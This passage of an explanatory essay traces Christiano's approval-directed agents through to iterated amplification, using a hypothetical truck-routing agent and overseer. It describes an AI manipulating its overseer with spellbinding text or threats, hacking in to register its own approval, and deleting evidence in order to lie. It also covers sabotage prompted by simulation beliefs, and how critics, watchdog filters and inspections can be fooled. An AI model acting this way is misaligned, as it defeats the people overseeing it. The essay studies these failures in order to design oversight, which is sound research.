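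When Arthur chooses a driving route, there is some protection because the description Hugh rates is separate from the action the truck carries out. A description that hypnotises Hugh could get a terrible route chosen, but driving the route would not hypnotise him. Advice takes effect when Hugh reads it, and he has to read it to rate it. Suppose Arthur can give an honest reply that Hugh would rate 0.8, or a spellbinding one that he would rate 1 after reading it but 0 if he had known beforehand what it would do to him. Asking Hugh to rate the reply as if nobody had sent it would not change these ratings, because he would read the same words as a reviewer that he would read as the person who asked.

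Hugh could have another instance of Arthur describe the reply without quoting it. But that description is also an answer, written by an instance that also seeks high ratings. In 2014, another reader had made the same complaint about stacking layers of approval, saying that each level can solve the problem for the level above, but the problem then recurs at its own level. Christiano responded that trouble arises only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one.

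In a later, more concrete version of the design, Christiano divided manipulation into attacks that Hugh can recover from and attacks that he can't. If Arthur tries to deceive Hugh, a rebuttal from another agent may correct the deception. If Arthur threatens Hugh, or breaks into his computer and registers approval before Hugh has consulted anyone, no rebuttal comes in time. Christiano said it was unclear how well the design would resist either kind of attack once the agents were much more intelligent than their users.

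He also considered training agents to imitate what a person would do, instead of maximising the person's approval. A good imitator would write a spellbinding message only if the person would have written one. But imitation is awkward for tasks that machines do better than people, or very differently from them, and bootstrapping is meant for such tasks.

### Actions too small to contain a plot

The other protection Christiano favoured was to divide Arthur's behaviour into small pieces. If Arthur sends instructions to a motor one bit at a time, each bit can count as an action. Arthur then chooses between only two options, neither of which contains a plan to seize control. Sending a long manipulative message would take many of these choices. As IssaRice summarises in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a harmful sequence gets through only if each step leading to it earns high approval on its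 own.

Rating small actions one at a time protects Hugh less than it seems to. The opening words of a manipulative message may be as harmless as those of an honest one, and Hugh would then rate them equally. To rate them differently, he needs to know how the agent plans to continue, but a whole plan can be large enough to contain an attack. Christiano granted that rating plans brings back an easier version of the problem, since people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions. IssaRice also points out that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as one action.

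MONA, the training method that Lindner discussed with Filan, applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the sum of two rewards. The first is an immediate reward, which mostly evaluates outcomes and is often zero for a step that only prepares for later ones. The second is an approval reward, which reflects how much sense people think the step makes in the long run.

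For example, suppose the truck's agent could delete its camera records of road signs today and deny tomorrow that it saw any limit. With invented figures, the delivery earns a reward of 1 if Hugh can't check the records and 0.7 if he can. Ordinary training credits the deletion with tomorrow's reward, so the agent learns to delete. MONA scores each action by its immediate reward, which is 0 either way, plus Hugh's approval, which is 0.1 for deleting the records and 0.6 for keeping them. The agent therefore keeps them, and has no reason to prepare a deception that would only raise later rewards.

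MONA works here only if Hugh can see what is wrong with deleting the records without being shown the lie they would have exposed, and only if the trick needs more than one step. If a single misleading answer raises the immediate reward by 0.3, MONA removes the incentive only if Hugh's approval of that answer is more than 0.3 lower than his approval of a truthful one. An answer that also fools Hugh gets both the higher reward and his approval. MONA therefore helps against manipulation that takes several steps, but the reader in 2014 was asking about one argument shown to one person.

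### Approval of the reasoning behind an answer

Hugh might still be able to judge the search that produced a manipulative answer, even if he can't safely judge the answer itself. Christiano's hope for approval-directed internal decisions rests on this. He argues on Arbital that a trick would earn Hugh's approval, but that the agent would not have chosen it for reasons Hugh approves of. In a later example, an agent looks for an unknown software flaw that would let it register maximal approval for itself. Hugh might never notice the result, but he would disapprove of the search if he saw it, so an agent that follows his approval at each internal step would not start searching.

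Christiano distinguished two ways to arrange this in *Abstract approval-direction*. Every internal decision could aim at a high rating for the final action, or each could have its own score for whether that step is a good one to take. He preferred separate scores, though he didn't see a serious problem with aiming at the final rating. He said that one can view backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each part of a neural network contributed to its output, as a crude link between the two. He warned on Arbital that if the link is too crude, engineers may think they are scoring each step when they are in fact rewarding whatever raises the final rating. The difference matters a great deal for manipulation, because an internal step that helps to find a spellbinding answer would score very well on the final rating, but Hugh would reject it if he judged the step itself.

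One critic doubted that internal approval avoids Hugh's errors, and thought it might only move them down a level. Hugh could approve of a method of reasoning he doesn't understand, just as he could approve of such an action. Another reader said an AI could use a circular argument to convince Hugh that its action is fine because he approves of the method that chose it, and that the method is fine because he approves of the action.

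This is the same ambiguity as in the endless consultation. If Hugh copies each rating from the other, two ratings of 1 are as consistent as two ratings of 0, so he needs independent evidence about the action or the method to choose between them. If he inspects the action by asking Arthur about it, he may face the same ambiguity again.

Engineers may not be able to make an agent's internal steps follow approval. Gradient descent works backwards from an agent's outputs, so it tends to reward internal processes for what they produce. Christiano asked whether human feedback could shape those processes directly instead. In 2018, he remarked in passing that internal approval wasn't really relevant to prosaic AGI, meaning general AI built with roughly today's methods. If so, internal approval offers the least protection for the kind of system that engineers build.

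He left open whether ordinary training produces manipulation or whether manipulation arises only when an agent explicitly reasons about how to get approval. Other researchers have disagreed about this in online discussions. One argued that an agent which merely acts on a learned prediction of approval was never selected to maximise a signal, so errors in the prediction are unlikely to turn it against people. The opposing argument is that approval-directed agents look for whatever a grader scores most highly, and so inherit every weakness of the grader. The second description seems closer to bootstrapping, because Arthur's rule is to take the action with the highest expected rating. How much the difference matters depends on how hard Arthur searches.

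### Handing over to a new overseer

Arthur may replace its overseer if the current one approves, so a manipulator needs to succeed only once. A later reader of the essay argued that someone is more likely to talk Hugh into handing over the role of overseer than to influence every decision Hugh makes. A manipulator who succeeds in 1% of attempts would spoil about ten of the next thousand ordinary decisions, but would control all of them if he succeeded at a handover. The reader suggested requiring an outside observer to approve any change of overseer, but saw that a manipulator might then manipulate the observer too.

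An agent could also prefer some of its overseer's judgments to others. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that learn their values over time. Such an agent acts on its current values, so if these conflict with the values it is about to learn, it can have a motive to interfere with how people select the new ones. The paper sets out conditions under which this happens and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

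Christiano's approach leaves the matter to the overseer, Hugh. On Arbital, he says that an approval-directed system inherits its stability or instability from its overseer. Arthur, the agent, will protect Hugh's position or help replace him, depending on which Hugh approves of. Christiano expected overseers to become wiser while their values stayed the same, and he called this a feature. But manipulation is a danger when Hugh can't recognise a bad argument, and if he can recognise a wiser successor with the same values, he can probably recognise a bad argument too.

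Hugh's judgment during a review depends on Arthur's advice, which changes whenever Arthur learns. Bootstrapping seems to avoid the issue because Hugh never leaves, but every round of training slightly replaces the overseer, and nobody asks the earlier one to approve the change. This keeps each handover small, as Christiano wanted, but it also removes the occasion for an outside observer to object.

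### Simulated overseers

If designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, the resulting agent might have a reason to deceive Hugh, the intended overseer. Any rational overseer specified by mistake would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the mistake and fix it, ending that overseer's influence. Christiano did not consider this a serious problem, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh probably specifies nothing coherent, rather than another mind about as intelligent as he is.

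He listed some exceptions, most of which seemed quite obscure to him, and thought learning from examples was especially vulnerable to them. One is that Arthur might come to believe it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to control its behaviour. Suppose Arthur's situation fits one real review and 99 simulated ones, and it considers each equally likely. The real Hugh would rate obedience 0.9 and sabotage 0, while the simulator would rate them 0 and 1. The expected rating is then 0.009 for obedience and 0.99 for sabotage.

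More training data from Hugh wouldn't correct this. The simulator can reproduce every rating Hugh has given and depart from them only at a moment it chooses, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Random reviews don't help either, because simulated reviews can also arrive at random. Christiano noted on Arbital that many actors might want to influence the predictions of powerful systems if they could do it with few resources. He also said it was hard to know how serious the problem would be.

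A related failure could occur without an outside simulator if the simplest program that explains Hugh's ratings has its own goals and imitates him to gain influence over Arthur. IssaRice describes the general worry that if the best way to predict an overseer involves creating goal-seeking processes inside the agent, those processes may eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

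Hugh could fall for the same idea himself. Someone who reflects for a very long time as part of a thought experiment may start to care less about the real world, or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano's answer was to ask only for what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. Staying close to ordinary life protects Hugh's beliefs, but it doesn't address Arthur's. For those, Christiano thought the most promising remedy was to shape how the agent reasons internally, which requires access to its reasoning that training on ratings alone doesn't provide.

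## Using a second copy to find faults in the first

It is harder for Arthur to mislead Hugh if an equally capable system looks for faults in Arthur's proposals. In the 2014 scheme, Hugh can ask any instance of Arthur for criticism, but no instance is permanently assigned to object. Christiano added that role in a later, more detailed version, *Concrete approval-directed agents* (Arbital, undated).

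### Two learners and a human

The design uses two separate learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes actions, as Arthur did, and B decides whether to challenge them. Both learn from scores between −1 and 1, and each chooses the output it expects to score highest if someone scores it. Hugh gives the scores, though Christiano now calls him the operator. Each time the system needs to act, it follows these steps:

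1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system takes the action at once and moves on to the next decision.
2. Otherwise, the system asks B for a 0 or a 1. If B outputs 0, the system takes the action and gives B a score of 0.
3. If B outputs 1, it has challenged the proposal. The system asks Hugh to score both the proposal and the challenge.
4. Hugh consults as many further approval-directed agents as he likes. They follow these same steps, except that they always give B a chance to challenge.
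5. Hugh gives A a score of +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system returns to step 1 without acting and asks A for a new proposal.

Suppose A proposes to drive the 12-tonne truck over the old bridge. Usually the truck would cross at once, but this time the proposal goes to B. B has the same record of the junction sign and its 10-tonne limit, so it challenges the proposal, and the truck waits. Hugh asks one new agent what could be wrong with crossing, and another whether that answer is right. He learns about the sign, scores A −1 and B +1, and the system asks A again. If A now proposes the detour, there is a 99% chance that the truck takes it without further checks.

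Hugh learns from B's challenge only that something may be wrong. He has to find out what it is from the agents he consults in step 4, and Christiano considered it critical that Hugh use them to identify possible faults and also to weigh those faults.

B couldn't have challenged the crossing if its information had left out the sign. Christiano wanted both learners to receive a description of the problem they face and what they know about the world, and he considered maintaining this description a subtle part of the design. He suggested treating "write this down" and "forget this" as actions that Hugh evaluates like any other. A would then need approval to erase the sign from the record.

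With these scores, B expects to gain from a challenge only if it thinks Hugh is more than 50% likely to uphold it. If *q* is the probability that he does, B's expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 for a challenge and 0 for silence. B would therefore let through an action that it thinks has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Hugh could lower the threshold to 20% by scoring an unjustified challenge −0.25 instead of −1.

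The threshold also depends on what Hugh will conclude, not on whether the action is faulty. Suppose B is 90% sure that an action is faulty, but Hugh and his assistants would find the fault, if there is one, only 40% of the time. Then *q* is 0.36, and B does best to stay silent.

In the 2014 scheme, a coin flip was enough to send an action to Hugh. Here the coin flip sends it to B, and Hugh sees only what B challenges, so B's silence matters more. This saves Hugh a great deal of time, but he never sees a fault that B overlooks, and B scores 0 for staying silent whether the action was sound or terrible. Hugh could guard against this by also reviewing a few of the proposals that B doesn't challenge.

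B can also challenge too often. The agents Hugh consults never skip B, so each of their answers may lead to another challenge and another session with Hugh. As with reviews in the 2014 scheme, the expected work has no limit if each session leads on average to at least one more.

Christiano emphasised that engineers could write this program with existing tools, which he considered unusual for a proposal meant to work with very capable AI. Most of the difficulty lies in A and B themselves. He didn't expect the program to match the best existing systems in most domains, and thought a version that worked well might have nothing in common with the original.

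### Three conditions for success

Arbital also sets a standard for judging the design. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that engineers can automate, using not much more than the usual resources and in a way that fits the operator's preferences. In Christiano's example, if engineers can train an AI that designs a rocket when doing so is the best way for it to make more paperclips, they should also be able to get a rocket design from the approval-directed system, without side effects the operator would dislike. He thought this depended on three hopes, which he named explicability, efficacy and soundness.

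Explicability means that an AI system can explain its choices nearly as well as it can make them. An explanation may take longer to produce than the decision, but it must be rigorous enough for someone to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. Engineers must also be able to train the system using feedback on its explanations alone. Christiano called this a tall order. It seems much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain to a human why a particular motor command suits the situation.

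Efficacy means that Hugh, with help from other agents, can evaluate these explanations as if he were as smart as the agents. He has to do this without an answer key. He can train his assistants however he wants, but all their direction has to come from his own choices.

Soundness means that A can't learn to earn good scores in some other way, for instance with useless actions that nobody can successfully criticise. Hugh can test this by running the evaluation, seeing which attacks occur and correcting for them. But he can only learn this way from attacks that do limited harm, and for some problems even a few failures are too many.

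Explicability and efficacy are easy to achieve when Hugh can let the agent do the task and score the result. Explanations matter when he can't tell whether the agent has succeeded, when the task takes a very long time, or when a trial would let the agent interfere with his evaluation. Christiano also acknowledged that soundness isn't really separate from explicability. If A can earn its score by attacking the evaluation, training it to explain itself well won't make it behave well.

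The truck example easily satisfies explicability, because one sentence about a sign is enough to explain it. An agent that chooses a box by a faint pattern in the wood may not satisfy it at all, in which case Hugh cannot evaluate B's challenge.

### Attacks without a rebuttal, and the watchdog

B protects Hugh against only some kinds of manipulation. Christiano thought that another agent might be able to rebut a lie, but that no rebuttal could help if a threat or a break-in made Hugh register approval before consulting anyone.

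B brings a proposal to Hugh's attention by challenging it, which creates a further problem if merely reading the proposal would compromise his judgment. A challenge would expose Hugh to the attack, but if B stays silent, the system carries out the action. Hugh would need other agents to examine the proposal before he reads it, and he would have to trust their account.

Christiano's main safeguard was experience. Before Hugh deals with A, he and the AI systems around him will have dealt with many systems only slightly less powerful than A, and during the evaluation he can consult others about as powerful as A. This helps most against attacks that resemble earlier ones. People can learn from a lie that another agent exposed last month, but an attack that succeeds completely may leave no one able to learn from it.

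An earlier version of the design had another safeguard, which Arbital calls a watchdog. Whenever Hugh consulted A or B, a slightly less intelligent algorithm, C, would filter the output first. A weaker filter seems easier to trust because it is less able to plan a deception. But A and B may implicitly communicate with C through the outputs it filters, so a message from A could supply a deception that C isn't clever enough to invent.

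Christiano concluded that C's limitations therefore prove little, and that B or a new approval-directed agent might as well do the filtering. He removed the watchdog and remarked that its failure might be a bad omen. His objection also applies to B, since A's proposals can carry messages to B as well as to C. B's main reason to resist those messages is that it earns a point for each challenge Hugh upholds.

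### Paying for disagreement

Christiano examines these incentives in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, which draws on discussions with Katja Grace. He imagines an employer who hires people much smarter than himself. To get a good layout for the components on a chip, the employer can test each proposal and pay for the best. But if he wants the employees to design an AI that shares his values, tests can't show whether it does, because an AI that shared the employees' values would also behave well while he was watching. He therefore hires two teams. Team A tries to give him an idea he will think is good, and team B tries to convince him that it isn't.

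Ideally, team B would be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to deliberate. It would also know everything team A knows and overhear as much of team A's thinking as possible, which would make deliberate deception very difficult. Christiano noted that two machines might share the same mental state. The best argument for using a copy as the critic is that it starts out with whatever the original knows.

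A critic this capable may find something wrong with every plan. Christiano suggested letting team A answer criticisms or revise its plan over several rounds, and counting only significant flaws. Team B might also insist that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain, make desperate emotional appeals, or try to frighten the employer. Then he would declare a tie, in which the employer drops the plan but team B earns nothing. In the design with two learners, Hugh could declare a tie by rejecting A's proposal and giving B's challenge a score of 0.

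Team B may instead hold back criticism of a plan it wants the employer to accept, and team A may notice this and propose plans that team B will like. Christiano's remedy was to make the rewards so large that both teams care much more about winning than about which plans the employer accepts. Team A also must not benefit when its first plan fails, so a new team should write the next one. The design with two learners returns to the same A after a challenge, but it trains A and B to choose each output for that output's score alone. If the training works, neither has a reason to lose one round to win another.

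It also matters whether team A earns its reward for a plan that sounds good before team B criticises it or for one that still looks good afterwards. Christiano preferred the first option if it works, even though the employer might have to reject many attractive but flawed plans. If team B can't find a fault in a plan that wasn't designed to withstand its criticism, the employer has good reason to be comfortable with the plan. But if team A designed the plan to survive that criticism, it may have faults that team B can't explain.

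In the design with two learners, Hugh scores A's proposal after his assistants have looked for faults, so training favours proposals that withstand their criticism. Christiano suggested adding a third team, C, better equipped than the other two, which could look for further flaws in plans that team B has failed to defeat. Team A would have no stake in the result. He didn't regard any of these ideas as a complete solution. Christiano and two colleagues later developed debate, a training method in which two AI systems compete.

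### What critics find

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's criticisms help people notice faults in a model's work. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and other web articles.

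In one example, the narrator of a story admires a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that the king is Steve, the player's character in the video game *Minecraft*. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game, which a reader can confirm from the last line.

People with help from the model found about 50% more faults than people without it. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people with help also found the intended fault 50% more often. These are relative gains, so a person who would catch four of ten planted faults alone would catch about six with help.

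Most of the faults that people reported with the model's help came from the model. They took about as many faults from it as unassisted people found by themselves, and added only about half that many of their own. They added fewer partly because the model had already pointed out faults they would have noticed anyway. But people may also search less when a model does it for them, which would make them less likely to notice the faults it misses.

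Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write summaries and criticise them, so any information the summariser had about its mistakes should also have been available to the critic. People had more trouble finding faults in the larger models' summaries, but the larger models were generally better at criticising their own work. The trend was similar but less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers. The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while the smallest showed no improvement.

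The researchers also compared how well a model can tell whether an answer contains a fault with how well it can describe the fault. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, which suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't express as criticism. This is evidence against explicability, at least for those models. In Christiano's design, B would also learn from such a gap to stay silent about faults it can detect but nobody can explain to Hugh.

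Their models learned to criticise by imitating human examples, without any reward for defeating an opponent. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic that was closer to the role Christiano gave B. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as a reviewer would. The OpenAI researchers then trained the critic by reinforcement learning from human judgments of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

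The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a person into rejecting good code. Human reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. So even where the critic was better at finding faults, people improved the result by judging its claims.

False alarms matter more when most of the work is sound. Suppose that 10% of A's proposals are faulty, and that B challenges 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. B then challenges 8% of all proposals correctly and 9% mistakenly, so Hugh would be wrong more often than right if he upheld every challenge. After enough unexplained false alarms, he may begin to dismiss valid challenges.

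How the assistant presents its criticism also affects how well people use it. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant improved their accuracy, but people relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This suggests that Hugh should ask for the photograph of the road sign before asking whether the crossing is safe.

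### When both copies make the same mistake

A critic is most useful when it notices what the first system missed, but a copy may miss the same things because it learned from the same data in the same way. Suppose the first copy, A, makes errors in 10% of its proposals, and the second copy, B, checks them. If B misses 20% of those errors, independently of what led A to make them, then 2% of all proposals contain errors that B doesn't catch. If B misses 80% because it shares A's mistakes, that figure rises to 8%, and B catches only a fifth of the errors.

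Adding more copies helps little. Suppose B misses 80% of A's errors because three-quarters of them fall in a blind spot that all copies share, while each copy misses 20% of the rest. The table shows what share of all proposals are errors that every critic misses.

| Number of critics | Independent critics | Copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 8.00% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 7.60% |
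| 3 | 0.08% | 7.52% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.50% |

Hugh can't detect this by watching how often the two learners disagree. If B raises no false alarms, the independent critic challenges 8% of proposals and the copy challenges only 2%. A therefore looks more reliable when the copy checks it, although four times as many errors get through.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a related bias when language models judged summaries. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than those from other sources, even when people considered them equally good. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of two other models and of humans with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew.

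Christiano's scoring would work against this bias, because B misses a chance to earn a point whenever it lets a recognisable fault pass. The scoring can't do this for a fault that Hugh and all his assistants also miss, because B would lose a point for challenging it.

A critic from another company may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across providers and architectures.

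*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a model's preference for its own work appears to be an extreme case of a wider bias. Among the models compared, mistakes also became more similar as capabilities increased. If this trend continues, critics will become less independent while people come to rely on them more.

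None of these three studies measures how many of A's errors a trained critic would miss. A model that gives the same wrong answer as another may still find the mistake when asked to check the reasoning, and the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained did find many errors in a similar model's code. The 60% figure shows that independence is a bad assumption, but we can't determine from it whether B's miss rate is closer to 20% or 80%.

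Goel and colleagues also studied weak models that train stronger ones, and found that the strong model gained more when the two had complementary knowledge. This is in tension with Arbital's advice to give the critic everything the first team knows. A copy is well placed to expose faults that A knows about and would prefer to hide, because the copy knows about them too, but it is poorly suited to finding honest mistakes. A different model would be better at that, though it may lack the knowledge needed to catch A hiding something.

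Hugh could consult both a copy of A and a different model. Suppose that errors again affect 10% of proposals and that A knows about half of them. The copy catches 90% of the errors A knows about and 10% of the others, while the different model catches 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. With these invented figures, 5% of proposals are errors that pass the copy, and 5.5% are errors that pass the different model. About 2.2% are errors that pass both, if the two critics miss errors independently within each group. More than four-fifths of these remaining errors are ones that A doesn't know it is making. To catch those, Hugh needs evidence that comes from neither model, such as driving the truck onto a scale.

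## How the idea became amplification

Adding a critic gives Hugh another source of advice, but his job is still to rate what Arthur proposes. From 2016 Christiano worked on a version in which Hugh instead joins several copies of Arthur to produce a better answer than Arthur could give alone. The next Arthur is then trained on their joint work.

Christiano first posted the essay *Capability amplification* (2019) on 2 October 2016. In it, he notes that he used to call this process "bootstrapping" but dropped the word because people use it for too many other things.

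### From a weak agent to a stronger one

The essay starts with a question-answering system *A* and defines *A*⁺ as the answer a person gives, within a time limit, using *A* and any other tools. In Christiano's example, the question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which *A* can't answer. The person asks *A* how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. *A* answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

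*A* supplied both figures but could not have given that reply itself. The person chose the questions and compared the figures. In the 2014 loop, Arthur would have had to propose "sugar" before Hugh could use the same questions to check it. In amplification, the assisted overseer produces the good answer without waiting for the agent to find it.

This takes far longer than asking *A*. Christiano allowed *A*⁺ a day to improve on an agent that runs in one second. Engineers therefore need to train a fast agent that captures some of the improvement. He sketched a sequence that begins with an agent *A*₀ that does nothing, so *A*₀⁺ is the person working alone. Engineers use *A*₀⁺ to define a reward function and train *A*₁ on it. The person then works with copies of *A*₁, and engineers use this stronger combination to train *A*₂. ALBA, a more explicit scheme that Christiano published the same year,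 also alternates between training an agent and building a slower, more powerful overseer from it.

This is the series of separate agents that a cautious designer might have preferred in 2014. Christiano argued that under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH.

He gave two reasons to think each step is feasible: the person starts with an agent only slightly weaker than the one they want, and they can take their time. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted the first reason in a comment on the essay. He argued that if engineers could efficiently strengthen any agent, they could start with a neural network with random settings and repeat the process until they had solved the whole problem. Shah thought the extra time and computing power were the more interesting advantage.

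Christiano also described an obstruction that may limit what repetition can achieve. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that turns any string of ones and zeros into a one or a zero. The only way to learn the result is to read the string to that person, at one digit per second. If each round of amplification lasts a day, no one can learn the result for a string longer than 86,400 digits, however many rounds they run.

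Whether this matters depends on what the rule contains. Christiano thought an agent could get by without detailed knowledge of human values, as long as it avoided terrible outcomes and left people in control. He was more worried about a rule that helps make accurate predictions, because an agent with that rule might outcompete one without it.

He concluded that capability amplification was probably a poor topic for machine learning researchers interested in alignment, and might better suit people with a philosophical focus. Less than two and a half years later, he had tested a version of capability amplification with machine learning.

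### The 2018 experiment

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the human expert *H* and the agent in training *X*. Amplifyᴴ(*X*) is the composite system in which *H* and several copies of *X* work together on a problem. *X* learns from this system as it would ordinarily learn from *H* alone. In their version, *H* divides a question into smaller ones, *X* answers those, and *H* decides the final answer.

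Four processes run in parallel throughout training:

1. The system draws a question. *H* asks *X* a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answers the original question. The system records everything *H* decided.
2. A second model, *H*′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions *H* would ask and how *H* would use the answers.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them in the same way, with *H*′ in place of *H*.
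4. *X* learns to give these answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

In one of the tasks, each of 64 items has an arrow pointing to an item, and the question is where a given number of arrows leads. Suppose the question is where 13 arrows lead from item 7. *H* asks *X* where six arrows lead from item 7, and *X* answers item 40. *H* then asks where six arrows lead from item 40, and *X* answers item 22. *H* can look up a single arrow without help, and finds that the one from item 22 leads to item 9, which is the answer. *X* learns to give this answer when asked about 13 arrows from item 7. Once *X* can follow 13 arrows reliably, *H* can use it to follow 26.

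Like the model of Hugh's ratings in 2014, *H*′ spares the human from taking part every time. But *H*′ has less to learn than the agent, because it has to learn that 13 is six plus six plus one but not where the arrows go.

For the experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program that divided the questions in each of five tasks, and counted how often they called it during training.

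| Task | What the agent had to find | Calls to the scripted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The item that a given number of arrows leads to | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
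| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

*X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a similar model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. An expert could never supply that many, but might supply a few thousand examples of how to divide a question. The experiment's main success was that an agent learned to answer questions that its teacher could divide but not answer directly.

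Mistakes can build up because each long question depends on answers to shorter ones. Suppose *X* is right 99% of the time about two or three arrows, copies its later training answers perfectly, and makes independent errors. Each doubling of the distance requires two correct answers from the level below, so accuracy falls to 98% for four to seven arrows and to 85% for 32 to 63. In the experiment, accuracy on the shortest questions quickly approached 100% because the script could answer them without *X*, so the longer questions built on mostly correct answers.

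The script for shortest paths was circular. To find the first step from one point to another, it asked *X* that same question, got an alternative that was sometimes a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. This resembles Christiano's earlier example of a person who asks for the best plan and compares it with their own. The circularity did no lasting harm because the script could check for itself whether two points were neighbours, and correct answers spread outward from there, but a person comparing two economic policies has no such check.

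Christiano and colleagues said that their results give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems. They argued that the division doesn't have to be efficient, because *X* has something to learn as long as several copies do a little better than one. To compare two designs for a city's public transport, a person could have copies of *X* estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve. The person would then decide how much each consideration counts. In amplification, Hugh's values enter through the questions he asks and the way he combines the answers, rather than through his ratings as in the 2014 loop.

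The table below shows that the parts of the 2014 loop changed at different times.

| | 2014 loop | 2016 sequence | 2018 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's task | Rate a proposed action | Do better than the agent, with its help | Divide a question and combine the answers |
| Adviser | Arthur as it currently is | The last completed agent | An average of recent versions of the agent |
| What the agent learns from | Ratings | A reward function | Answers |
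| Order of training | One continuous loop | One agent after another | One continuous loop |

The 2018 experiment returned to the 2014 approach of training a single agent throughout. Its adviser was an average of the agent's recent versions, a compromise between a live adviser and a frozen one. Early tests suggested that averaging made training more stable, which is useful when the adviser changes with every round.

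Later in 2018, Christiano placed the bootstrapping post in the "Basic intuition" part of his *Iterated Amplification* series. He wrote that these intuitions motivate the scheme and may be more important than the scheme itself, though they are much less formal. Amplification replaces Hugh's rating with a joint answer, but it still assumes that a weaker agent with more time and help can guide a slightly stronger one. The bootstrapping post presents that assumption in a few sentences, so it fits well in this part and would remain relevant even if researchers dropped every detail of the 2018 method.

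### Learning answers or seeking approval

Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, unlike in their experiment, engineers would learn a reward function from the assisted expert's judgments and train *X* to maximise it. This is much closer to what Arthur does.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two methods of amplification. In imitative amplification, a model learns to give the answer that a person would give with the model's help. In approval-based amplification, it learns to give the answer that the assisted person would approve of most.

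In the truck example, suppose Hugh asks what could make the bridge unsafe. Suppose also that an assisted Hugh would overlook the road sign if he answered the question himself. An imitator would then overlook it too. An agent that seeks approval might mention the sign, because Hugh would see its importance as soon as he heard about it, but the agent might also invent a more impressive danger.

Hubinger sees the same trade-off. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they think of them, approval-based amplification could produce ideas that no person would have had. It could also produce convincing but useless ideas, and if their faults take years to appear, the method will seem to work better than it does. He also thinks rewarding a model for a person's approval might make it more likely to deceive that person, or to hide facts when someone inspects it.

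The two methods also approach different limits. With unlimited data, computing power and training time, imitative amplification approaches HCH, which consists entirely of people consulting people. Approval-based amplification approaches a chain of alternating people and models, in which each model seeks the approval of a person who consults an older model. Showing that this chain is safe would require knowing how the trained models behave at every level. The 2014 loop raises the same difficulty, except that the adviser is the current Arthur instead of an older model.

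Hubinger notes that approval can lead back to HCH if Hugh rates each answer by how close it is to what he would have said before seeing it. He would then give a low rating to a brilliant answer he hadn't thought of, so this version loses the main attraction of approval.

He also adds an inspection that the 2014 loop lacks, in which the assisted person looks for signs of deception using tools that reveal the model's inner workings. A deceptive model may already have learned to hide if inspections are only occasional, and if engineers train the model to pass them, it may learn to do so without being honest.

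Two other methods from 2018 use AI systems to help a person judge. Christiano and colleagues explain that in debate, the person's subquestions go to an opponent trained to defend one side, while in amplification an independent copy answers each one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which trains agents on human feedback and has them help people evaluate the next agent's work, so it is closer to the 2014 loop.

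### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky set out his doubts about amplification in March 2018. MIRI (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published them that May with Christiano's replies.

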